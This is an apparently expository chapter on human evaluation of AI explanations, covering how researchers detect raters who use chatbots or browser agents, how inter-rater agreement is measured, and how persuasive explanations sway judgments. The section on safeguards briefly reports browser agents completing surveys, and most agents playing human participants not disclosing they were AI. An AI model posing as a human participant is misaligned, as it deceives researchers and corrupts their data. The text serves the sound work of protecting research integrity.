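The simplest safeguard is to ask raters not to use AI, but the wording matters. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking for a summary "in your own words" had almost no effect. A direct request, combined with showing the text as an image, cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI and flagged none of them, compared with four in the basic version, but a difference of four people could easily be chance.

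Clear instructions also stop some agents from finishing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial browser agents on their survey 270 times. The agents finished 63 times and disclosed that they were AI in 61 of those. Google's Gemini agent always refused. Anthropic's Claude agent finished 17 of 30 runs of the basic survey, but none of the 30 runs in which the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent finished seven of its 30 runs with that request. But disclosure depends on the agent and its instructions. When Rilla and colleagues had nine agents play human participants, only one regularly disclosed that it was AI.

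Honest raters need only a few seconds to read a request not to use AI, but it can make them overcautious. When Veselovsky and colleagues directly told people not to use AI, they kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries, perhaps because they were wary of reusing its wording.

Attention checks are still good at catching people who don't read, but they are weaker against AI because a chatbot can follow an instruction to select a particular option. *e-ViL* has raters answer the question before judging its explanation, and this safeguard has the same weakness. Questions that need a written answer are more useful for detecting AI use. Xu and Malkin asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, and 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 people. Still, 30 suspected users named someone else, and a person can name a scientist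 without using AI. In a plausibility study, raters could write a sentence defending a few of their ratings, which would also show what they thought the question meant. Researchers should pay them for the extra time.

Behavioural signals catch more people who use AI, but are also more likely to flag people who don't. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) ran a study on Prolific similar to a plausibility study. Participants read Reddit posts and clicked to rate how distressed the writer was. The researchers prohibited AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. At the screening stage, they flagged 38% of the people who started the study. This figure isn't a rate of AI use, because people may copy text to look up a word or out of habit.

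Speed is an especially unreliable sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 counted unusually fast work as a sign of them. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, people who admitted using AI took 22% less time than the rest. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than other participants, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six.

Blocking copy and paste can also make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin blocked it for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to questions that asked for an opinion.

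When few raters use AI, even an accurate test flags mostly honest people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 raters use an agent, and a test catches all ten but also flags 2.4% of honest raters, the rate for Chen, Urminsky and colleagues' tests. It would flag about 24 honest people along with the ten. Wrongly flagged raters may lose work or pay. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 17 had rejected submissions that they believed came from AI, 17 had blocked the workers and seven had withheld payment.

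Xu and Malkin paid all participants, including those they suspected of using AI. Paying flagged raters but excluding their ratings from the main analysis protects both the data and the raters. Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest comparing the results with and without the suspect responses, which would show readers whether the ranking of models depends on those responses.

A more expensive option is to recruit from a panel whose operator knows its members and follows their work over time. Gordon and colleagues found that such panels gave better data than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' participants. The difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers, and the panels were also the cheapest choice after the researchers discarded bad responses. Rothschild and colleagues make the same case, but one of them works for Prolific, which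 runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, also concludes that supervised or identity-checked studies carry less risk, but notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against determined cheating.

Supervising raters, in a laboratory or over video, gives the strongest assurance that their clicks are their own, because someone can see how they work. It also costs the most, and raters give up some privacy and the freedom to choose their hours. A study that can afford only a dozen supervised raters gets a score that reflects a few people's tastes.

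### Which earlier ratings are open to doubt

Workers are very unlikely to have used AI to answer before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though one could conceivably have used an earlier model. The ratings from before the release include those collected by Narang, Kayser, Wiegreffe, Marasović and their colleagues from 2020 and 2021, on which most of the standard protocols are based. Those workers could still have been careless.

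Later ratings need more caution, and how much depends on the platform. Mechanical Turk ratings are open to doubt from 2023 onwards, and those from 2025 until the platform closed in September 2026 deserve little trust unless the researchers can show how they screened the raters. On Prolific, the 2025 figures of 8% and 9% suggest a modest problem for written answers. AI use at those rates would rarely overturn a large difference between two models, but it could matter when the gap is only a few points. The 2023 rate of about a third is more worrying, but it comes from a task unusually well suited to chatbots.

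Jiang and colleagues' ratings fall in the doubtful period, because they cover explanations by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The human ratings in the 2025 and 2026 studies by Palta, Yang, Wardatzky and their colleagues also fall in that period. The dates show only that raters could have used AI, and none of the rates in the table comes from these studies.

Researchers who kept each rater's answers can still check them for AI use with Zhang and colleagues' method. It requires a new set of labels from a model that raters might have used at the time, but no keystroke records. If only the average scores survive, researchers cannot check for AI use.

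## Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers who keep each rater's answers can also check how often the raters agreed. Plausibility studies usually report agreement as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. A low value of either may mean that raters were careless, but it can also result from a vague question, differences of taste, or raters accepting nearly everything.

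### Fleiss' kappa

Three raters form three pairs, and the agreement on an item is the share of pairs that gave the same answer. All three raters preferred GPT-3's sentence about the job to the CoS-E fragment, so the agreement was 1. Two preferred GPT-3's sentence to the ECQA entry, so only one of the three pairs matched and the agreement was 1/3. The observed agreement is the average of these figures over all items.

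Some answers would match even if nobody read the explanations. To estimate how many, researchers treat each answer as a random draw from all the answers in the study. If a share *p* of the answers are yes and the rest are no, two random answers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Kappa is the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

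Wiegreffe and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate kappa for 1,250 GPT-3 explanations of CommonsenseQA answers. All three raters accepted 397 explanations, two accepted 328, one accepted 227, and none accepted 298. Each of the 695 unanimous verdicts counts as 1 and each of the 555 split verdicts as 1/3, so the observed agreement is (695 + 185) / 1,250 = 0.704. Of all the votes, 55.3% were to accept, so chance agreement is 0.553² + 0.447² = 0.506. Kappa is therefore (0.704 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.40.

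The calculation doesn't use information about who gave which answer. This suits crowd work, where different people rate different explanations, but it also means that kappa can't show whether one strict rater caused most of the disagreement.

### Ordered scales and missing ratings

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

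For yes-or-no questions that every rater answered, alpha and kappa give almost identical values. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) simulated 81 combinations of raters, categories and sample sizes and found no meaningful difference between the two. They differ on ordered scales because alpha can count some disagreements as larger than others, while kappa counts "yes" versus "weak yes" the same as "yes" versus "no".

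Suppose two raters judge 100 explanations on the four-answer scale. They give the same answer to 60 of them, 15 for each answer. The table shows two ways they could disagree about the other 40.

| | Near misses | Wider gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 60 | 60 |
| Yes and weak yes | 20 | 0 |
| No and weak no | 20 | 0 |
| Yes and no | 0 | 20 |
| Weak yes and weak no | 0 | 20 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.47 | 0.47 |
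| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.20 |

Each answer makes up a quarter of the ratings in both columns, so kappa is the same for both. Alpha usually measures disagreement as the squared distance between two ratings, which is 1 for neighbouring answers, 4 for answers two steps apart, and 9 for yes against no. The average squared distance is 0.40 in the column with near misses and 2.00 in the column with wider gaps. For two ratings drawn at random from the whole set, it would be 2.51, which gives alphas of 0.84 and 0.20. Reporting only kappa would hide the difference between raters who nearly agree and raters who often reach opposite verdicts.

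Alpha has several versions, and papers don't always state which one they use. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) reports three values of alpha for the same small dataset: 0.743 when the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as numbers with equal steps between them.

The version for ranks can give odd results on skewed ratings because it measures the distance between two answers by how many ratings fall between them. In *e-ViL*'s ratings of human-written VQA-X explanations, 66.3% of the answers were yes, 25.1% weak yes, 4.5% weak no and 4.1% no. This puts yes and weak yes 45.7 units apart, but weak no and no only 4.3. The distances are squared, so a disagreement between yes and weak yes counts more than 100 times as much as one between weak no and no. The equal-step version is the better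 choice for a study that scores its answers as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, because it penalises disagreements by how much they change the score.

Alpha also handles missing ratings better. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every explanation, so researchers have to drop explanations with missing ratings. If half of all ratings go missing at random, an explanation with five raters has a 1 in 32 chance of keeping all five. Alpha uses every explanation with at least two ratings, and weights the pairs of ratings so that each rating counts once, however many raters an explanation had. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of their simulated ratings, kappa was 24% to 26% too low on average, while alpha was off by less than 1%.

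That result assumes the gaps are random, which is often untrue in plausibility studies. *e-ViL* discarded ratings from people who got the question wrong. For CommonsenseQA, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked only the raters who found new information in an explanation whether that information supported the answer. Alpha can be calculated in both cases, but it describes only the ratings that remain. A rater who thought GPT-3's sentence about the job merely repeated the question would be missing from the alpha for support.

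### When raters accept nearly everything

Kappa can differ widely between two studies whose raters agree equally often. Suppose three raters accept or reject 100 explanations in each of these studies:

| | Nearly all good | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 84 | 42 |
| Two accept | 15 | 9 |
| One accepts | 0 | 6 |
| None accepts | 1 | 43 |
| Share of votes to accept | 94% | 50% |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
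| Chance agreement | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

Both studies have 85 unanimous verdicts and 15 split ones. But when 94% of all votes are to accept, two random votes would match 88.7% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is hardly better than chance. Many papers would label a kappa of 0.11 "slight" agreement and a kappa of 0.80 "substantial". In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted and that many dataset papers report kappa without considering how skewed the answers are.

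Wiegreffe and colleagues' ratings of GPT-3's grammar are a real example. Raters called nearly all of the 250 CommonsenseQA explanations grammatical, with an average rating of 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, but alpha was −0.01. These figures could have come from six explanations receiving one no vote each, with the other 744 votes all yes. Pairs of raters would then have agreed 98.4% of the time, but alpha would still be −0.01 because no two raters objected to the same explanation.

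Alpha is also unstable in such data. If all three raters had rejected a seventh explanation, alpha would have risen to 0.33, and the average grammar score would still round to 1.0. GPT-3's explanations for SNLI also averaged 1.0 for grammar, with an alpha of 0.39. The difference between −0.01 and 0.39 may therefore depend on one or two explanations.

Several recent papers add or substitute a measure that is less sensitive to skew:

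- *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had two annotators check samples of a system's output. It reports raw agreement and AC1 alongside Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two raters. Cohen's kappa was 0.000 wherever one annotator had given the same answer to every item, since raw and chance agreement are then equal.
- *ViDoRe V3* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.469 and an AC2 of 0.760 for the same ratings of whether pages were relevant to a query. A model had already removed most irrelevant pages, so the ratings were skewed.
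- *RupeeBias* (2026) gives only PABAK, a kappa that assumes every answer is equally likely by chance, because its raters had accepted nearly all of the translations they checked.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. AC1 is for unordered answers, and AC2 is a weighted version for ordered ones. For yes-or-no questions, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall proportion of yes answers, so chance agreement falls as the answers become more skewed. In the study where nearly all explanations are good, AC1 is 0.89 and PABAK is 0.80.

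These higher values don't show that the raters read the explanations. Raters who ignored them and clicked yes at random 94% of the time would agree on 88.7% of pairs, for an AC1 of 0.87 and a PABAK of 0.77, but a kappa of zero. PABAK also rises if the researcher adds options that nobody chooses. With the same 90% agreement, adding two such options raises it from 0.80 to 0.87. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) makes this objection to an older coefficient with the same formula.

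AC1 is useful for showing that raters usually gave the same answer. Kappa is a better test of whether they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but it needs enough bad explanations. Adding a few deliberately bad ones would show whether raters catch them. A table counting unanimous and split verdicts is more useful than any single coefficient, because readers can calculate all of these measures from it.

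### Agreement in published plausibility studies

Marasović and colleagues reported Fleiss' kappa for each model and dataset in FEB. The explanations come from the obsolete models in the table of FEB scores above.

| Explanations from | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC, all posts | SBIC, offensive | SBIC, not offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small T5-type model | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
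| Large T5-type model | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Raters agreed least on ECQA, where kappa was lowest for GPT-3's explanations, at 0.12. Kappa for the human-written ECQA explanations is 0.45 in the paper's table but 0.34 in its text. On every dataset except ComVE, raters agreed less about GPT-3's explanations than about those written by people or the T5-type models. Marasović and colleagues call the ECQA result the most concerning and leave its causes to future work.

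The SBIC figures appear to differ from ordinary Fleiss' kappas, because in every row the value for all posts is the average of the values for offensive and harmless posts. Fleiss' kappa doesn't normally average like this, since combining posts whose explanations raters mostly rejected with posts whose explanations they nearly always accepted changes the chance agreement. The values would average if the software had assumed that all four answers were equally likely by chance, as PABAK does. That assumption would also explain how kappa could exceed 0.80 for harmless posts, where almost every rating was a yes. If the software did assume this, a kappa of 0.12 means that two raters gave the same answer 34% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The calculation also ignores the order of the four answers, so part of the disagreement may be between yes and weak yes.

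Wiegreffe and colleagues used the version of alpha that assumes equal steps between ratings. In the last row of this table, each rating of each quality counts as a separate item.

| Quality | GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3, SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Factuality | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Grammar | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
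| New information | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Support for the answer | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Amount of information | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Acceptability | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| All qualities pooled | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The pooled row makes agreement look better than it was. For GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA, the pooled alpha of 0.38 is higher than six of the seven separate values. Raters mostly agreed that GPT-3's sentences were grammatical and often lacked new information, and pooling counts this as agreement. But they agreed little about which sentences had new information (alpha = 0.09).

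In head-to-head comparisons, alpha ranged from 0.05 to about 0.5. For the accept-or-reject task, it was 0.40 on the CommonsenseQA test questions and 0.50 on the SNLI ones. It was 0.47 for the new group of raters who judged the same SNLI explanations.

None of these tables gives a margin of error for kappa or alpha. Zapf and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means resampling the explanations with replacement, keeping all the ratings of each, and recalculating the coefficient. They did this 1,000 times per dataset and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The choice of software matters because some statistics packages include a different bootstrap method, proposed by Krippendorff, whose nominal 95% interval contained the true alpha only about 60% of the time.

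### Why raters disagree

Raters who answer at random push kappa towards zero, so carelessness can't easily explain a value below zero, such as the −0.14 for new information in e-SNLI. Suppose every explanation has one strict rater, who never counts a rewording as new, and two lenient raters, who always do. Each verdict then splits two to one. Observed agreement is 1/3, chance agreement is 5/9, and kappa is −0.5, even though every rater applies a clear standard consistently. A mixture of such standards could produce the small negative values in the e-SNLI column, but so could chance.

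Raters may apply different standards because the rating question is vague. "New" could mean any fact that the original question doesn't mention, or only a fact that helps explain the answer. Some disagreement is also inevitable when raters decide for themselves what is relevant, as Wiegreffe and colleagues let them do.

Raters also disagree when the question is clear. A rater who knows how hiring works may find GPT-3's sentence sufficient, while another may want the interview mentioned. Fluent but thin explanations probably cause more of these disagreements than nonsense does, because nearly everyone rejects nonsense. This could explain why raters agreed less about GPT-3's explanations in most of FEB, but it doesn't fit ComVE, where they agreed most about GPT-3's.

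On ECQA, raters did not answer the question first, so carelessness is harder to rule out. It would be an unlikely cause of disagreement about GPT-3's explanations if the raters in GPT-3's batch agreed about the human-written ones. We can't check this from the published kappa of 0.45 for human-written explanations, because it is averaged over the batches for all the models.

Researchers could separate the causes of disagreement by having each rater judge some of the same explanations again a few days later. A rater who often changes their verdict is careless or unsure. One who repeats their verdicts but differs from other raters has a stable standard, and a one-sentence justification would show whether they read the question differently or wanted more from an explanation.

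Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, argue that datasets should preserve disagreement. They asked people to rate how plausible short events were, such as a cat eating a sardine or rain breaking a belly, and found that raters disagreed more about the implausible events. Disagreement about explanations should be preserved too, because an explanation that everyone finds middling can have the same average rating as one that half the raters love and the rest reject. A developer may prefer the first if all users must get the same explanation, but may want the second if different users can get different ones.

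Publishing the spread of ratings lets readers see this difference and check the reported agreement. Wiegreffe and colleagues' vote counts for the SNLI test set give an agreement of 0.50, which matches their table. A footnote gives alpha as 0.39 for all the SNLI judgements, but the table's values for the separate sets range from 0.47 to 0.51, so the footnote is probably wrong.

### Removing raters and rewriting questions

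Even high agreement doesn't prove that the ratings measure plausibility. As Artstein and Poesio point out, two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Three hurried raters who don't know the distance between Los Angeles and Chicago might all accept the argument that a 1,948 km wall could connect the two cities. Raters would also agree very closely if they were asked whether an explanation mentions the answer. All three explanations for the job question contain the words "being employed", so all three would pass, including the unreadable CoS-E fragment.

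Raising agreement can make the ratings worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues went through three or four versions of their questions and interface to get agreement as high as they could. Rewriting a question helps when it removes an ambiguity, but a researcher who looks only at alpha will tend to keep questions about easily visible features and drop those that require judgement. To guard against this, researchers can include explanations with known faults in each pilot and check that a new wording helps raters catch more of them.

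Removing raters carries a similar risk. Wiegreffe and colleagues removed people who worked unreasonably fast and those whose removal substantially raised alpha, then had others redo their work. Suppose ten raters judge 90 explanations, of which 30 are informative, 30 only restate the answer and 30 are nonsense. All ten accept the informative ones and reject the nonsense, but only seven accept the restatements. Kappa is 0.68. If the researcher removes the three stricter raters, who may have been the most careful readers in the study, kappa rises to 1 and acceptance of the restatements rises from 70% to 100%. A model that mostly restates answers, as GPT-3 did with the job question, would gain the most.

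Eichel and Schulte im Walde also filtered by agreement, although they argue for preserving disagreement. They started with 21,317 ratings and excluded people who had rated fewer than ten events, who had called most of the real events from Wikipedia implausible, or whose average agreement with other raters was too low. They then dropped events with fewer than eight ratings, which left 15,571 ratings, 27% fewer. They reported an agreement of 0.64 on the same measure they had used to exclude raters. Some of the excluded people were probably spammers, but the filter would have raised the figure even if none had been, because even equally careful raters differ in how much they agree with others, and the filter removes those who agree least.

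It is safer to exclude raters for reasons that don't depend on their opinions, such as failing questions with known answers or working faster than anyone can read. Researchers should set the exclusion rules before they see the scores, and report agreement and model rankings both with and without the excluded raters.

### Agreement and the precision of a score

A model's average score can be precise even when raters rarely agree on individual items. When raters compared GPT-3's filtered explanations with ECQA's, 70.1% of the votes went to GPT-3's and 19.9% to ECQA's, but alpha was 0.05. Random clicking would have split the votes about evenly. If every vote had a 70% chance of going to GPT-3 whatever the question, alpha would be about zero, but the overall preference would still be real. With alpha this low, we can't reliably tell from the votes which of GPT-3's explanations were better than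 ECQA's for the same question.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, shows how much averaging helps with individual explanations. Let *r* be the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between explanations. The rest, 1 − *r*, is noise. Averaging *k* raters divides the noise by *k* and leaves the real differences unchanged, so the reliability of the average is

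*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the single-rater reliability *r* is 0.30, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, and the average of nine has a reliability of 2.7/3.4 = 0.79. A reliability of 0.56 means that if another three people rated the same explanations, their average ratings would correlate at about 0.56 with those of the first three. The equal-step alpha closely estimates *r*, so Wiegreffe and colleagues' alpha of 0.28 for the acceptability of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations implies a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of three raters.

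The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so it doesn't cover shared errors such as the order effect in Mathur and colleagues' data.

The number of raters each explanation needs depends on the study's purpose. The table shows three ways to divide 1,080 ratings of one model's explanations, assuming a single-rater reliability of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 40 points between individual ratings on a 100-point scale. The standard error is how much the model's average rating would typically vary from sample to sample.

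| Explanations | Raters for each | Reliability of one explanation's score | Standard error of the model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.2 points |
| 360 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.5 points |
| 120 | 9 | 0.79 | 2.2 points |

For comparing models, a fixed budget is better spent on rating more explanations, with several raters for only some of them so that researchers can still measure agreement. More raters per explanation are worth the money when each explanation's score matters, as it does in training a filter or testing an automatic metric.

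FEB shows that good agreement between raters does not guarantee precise scores. On e-SNLI, where agreement was fairly good, the large T5-type model scored 41.6 with a standard error of 2.1, and GPT-3 scored 42.4 with a standard error of 2.2. The difference is 0.8 points, with a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.2²) = 3.0. The 95% interval runs from about 5 points in favour of the T5-type model to 7 points in favour of GPT-3, so the study found no detectable difference. Detecting a gap of 0.8 points would take roughly 20,000 explanations per model.

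On ECQA, where raters agreed much less, GPT-3 scored 45.1 (standard error 1.4) and the large T5-type model scored 34.2 (standard error 1.6), a difference of 10.9 points with an interval from about 7 to 15. The standard errors are smaller than on e-SNLI partly because the raters agreed less. An explanation's average is often 0 or 100 when its three raters agree and near the middle when they disagree, so more disagreement makes the averages vary less between explanations.

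Readers also need to check that a published error is labeled correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues list an average acceptability of 0.5 with a "standard error" of 0.6 for GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard error of an average over 250 explanations can't exceed about 0.06, so the published figure must be the standard deviation. The standard error is 0.6/√250, or about 0.04. ECQA's average of 0.1 has the same standard error, so the difference between the two sets is clear, although the table's label suggests otherwise.

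### Accounting for repeated raters

Standard errors like FEB's leave out the uncertainty from having hired these particular raters. A mixed-effects model, a type of regression that estimates several sources of variation at once, can include it:

rating = average for the model + effect of the explanation + leniency of the rater + noise

The analysis treats both the explanations and the raters as samples from larger populations. Suppose raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 10 points, and ten raters share one model's explanations equally. Their average leniency then has a standard error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. Suppose also that ten other people rate a second model, and that the choice of explanations adds a standard error of 1.5 points to each model's average. The difference between the models then has a standard error of about 4.9 points. Ignoring the raters would reduce this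 estimate to 2.1 points and make a 6-point gap look like strong evidence of a difference, although the gap is only 1.2 times its true standard error.

Unequal workloads increase the error from leniency. If one of ten raters supplies half of the ratings and the other nine share the rest equally, the batch is as precise as one from about 3.6 equally active raters, and the error rises from 3.2 to 5.3 points.

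When the same people rate both models in equal proportions, their general leniency cancels out of the comparison, but their tastes may not. A rater who dislikes restatements will mark down a model that produces many of them, so the regression should also let the difference between the models' ratings vary by rater. If the models answered the same questions, it should include an effect for each question too, since some answers are harder to justify. An ordinal regression avoids assuming that the steps on the four-answer scale are equal.

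A mixed-effects model can't make up for having only three or four raters, because so few people give a poor estimate of how much raters differ. It also can't fully separate differences between the models being evaluated from differences between raters if nobody rated more than one model. Fitting it requires a record of who gave each rating. Researchers can publish this record without identifying anyone by releasing the individual ratings with each worker's account number replaced by a random code.

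## Persuasive explanations and whether they help people

Raters can agree that an explanation is convincing even when the answer it supports is wrong. To measure how much explanations sway people, researchers have them judge the answer with and without an explanation. If the researchers know which answers are right, they can also check whether explanations lead people towards right answers or towards whichever answer the explanation supports.

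### Arguments that change ratings of answers

Palta and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a major NLP conference in July 2026, took 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQa, a dataset about everyday social situations. They paired each question with its correct answer and with one wrong answer, making 200 pairs. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. Its argument against "bedroom" as a private place to listen to talk radio was that people in many households share the room. Such arguments point out circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely, but they add no evidence about the situation.

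People rated each answer, not the argument, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each answer got five ratings with the argument for it shown, five with the argument against it and five with both, for a total of 3,000 new ratings. The ratings without an argument came from the researchers' 2024 study. Seventeen language models also rated the answers, eight from OpenAI and nine from other developers. The table shows how far average ratings moved from the ratings without an argument. In each cell, the first number is for Social IQa and the second is for CommonsenseQA.

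| Argument shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Correct | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.26, +0.25 | +0.42, +0.31 |
| For | Wrong | +0.47, +0.45 | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.82, +0.92 |
| Against | Correct | −1.39, −1.08 | −1.70, −1.74 | −1.09, −1.21 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.49, −0.45 | −0.74, −0.76 | −0.45, −0.47 |
| Both | Correct | −0.75, −0.65 | −0.60, −0.54 | −0.32, −0.36 |
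| Both | Wrong | +0.05, −0.17 | +0.16, +0.25 | +0.22, +0.30 |

Seeing an argument for an answer made people rate wrong answers as more plausible and correct answers as less plausible. These effects nearly cancel when averaged over both kinds of answer, with a mean change of +0.1 on Social IQa and zero on CommonsenseQA. But people who saw an argument were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as the gap in plausibility ratings shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on Social IQa and from 1.94 to 1.05 on CommonsenseQA.

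Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes it seem less likely. If an argument calls an answer "plausible", a reader may take that to mean "no more than plausible" and lower a rating that would have been "very likely". Alternatively, the new raters may have used the ends of the scale less than the 2024 raters did, which would also raise low ratings and lower high ones. That can't fully explain the results, because arguments against the wrong answers lowered their already low ratings further. Among the new ratings alone, without the 2024 baseline, wrong answers scored 0.96 points higher on Social IQa with an argument for them than with one against them, and 0.90 points higher on CommonsenseQA.

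Arguments for correct answers raised the models' ratings of those answers but lowered people's. Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings about twice as much as people's. The researchers kept the OpenAI models separate in case they favoured text by GPT-4o, but supporting arguments changed the other models' ratings almost as much. All 17 models are now old.

The paper also reports that answers with high initial ratings were less likely to rise, and calls this an anchoring effect. The initial ratings came from a separate study, so this isn't evidence that individuals stuck to a first impression. Chance would produce some of the same pattern, because an answer that happened to get five generous ratings in 2024 would probably score lower the next time, with or without an argument.

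### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

The supporting arguments in that study concerned everyday life, where most people can judge an answer for themselves. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used exam-style questions in fields such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. The researchers showed each of 205 people 10 right AI answers with valid explanations and 30 wrong ones with explanations that defended them. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations, and the researchers removed those that an AI judge had rated least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

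In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison probably makes people look easier to fool than they were, because someone who spotted a mistake may have said they relied on their own knowledge instead. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all answers, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right ones.

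Difficulty mattered more than that overall difference suggests. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 to 4.76). In mathematics and logic, where a reader can sometimes follow the steps and find the error, they trusted wrong answers much less (3.95 to 4.98).

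Some of these participants came from Mechanical Turk, where other studies found heavy AI use in 2025. The study also measured stated trust rather than decisions, and the two can differ. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then reconsidered after seeing fake AI predictions, half of which were wrong. People who also saw invented explanations for the predictions followed the AI less often but reported trusting it more. Only 31 people completed the full trust questionnaire, so the evidence for higher trust is weak.

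### Lay and expert raters

If people accept wrong answers because they can't check them, experts should be harder to mislead. Fan and colleagues found some support for this. People with a master's degree trusted wrong answers 0.59 points less than right ones, compared with 0.19 points less among those with less formal education or some college.

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared how nine AI specialists and 11 lay people rated pairs of replies in 20 conversations about a program's predictions of credit risk or diabetes risk. One reply in each pair came from a template, a prewritten text with the relevant details filled in. An OpenAI model wrote the other from the same information. The model is listed as GPT-4.1 in one place in the paper and GPT-4o in another.

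| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay: template | Lay: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups found the model's replies more plausible and more useful than the templates. Experts rated the replies as less factually correct, while lay people rated them as slightly more correct, although the lay difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). The paper attributes this to experts being harsher on the model, but the two groups gave its replies nearly the same average for correctness (3.82 and 3.79). They disagreed about the templates, which lay people may have marked down for being dry and technical, even though they were accurate.

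Experts were much harsher on explanations of how strongly each input had affected the prediction. They gave the model's versions 2.35 for correctness and the templates 4.55. The model had sometimes misread which direction on a chart was favourable. Lay raters also scored the model's versions lower than the templates (3.29 to 3.91), but still preferred the model's versions overall.

The study is too small to settle how experts and lay people differ. Its significance tests treat about 125 expert ratings as independent, although they came from only nine people. Agreement between raters on factual correctness (alpha) was close to zero in both groups, even though the researchers calculated it from the three raters who agreed most. The researchers also did not match the two kinds of reply for fluency, so raters may have favored replies that were better written.

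Experts and lay people can also disagree about advice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts scored chatbot answers for people whose abusers use technology to harass or monitor them. Lay participants did not rate answers as significantly easier to act on when experts had marked them as perfect.

### Length, fluency and tone

In Palta and colleagues' data, the number of words in an argument had almost no linear relationship with how far a rating moved, for people or models. But the published examples are all short, so this is weak evidence about explanations several paragraphs long.

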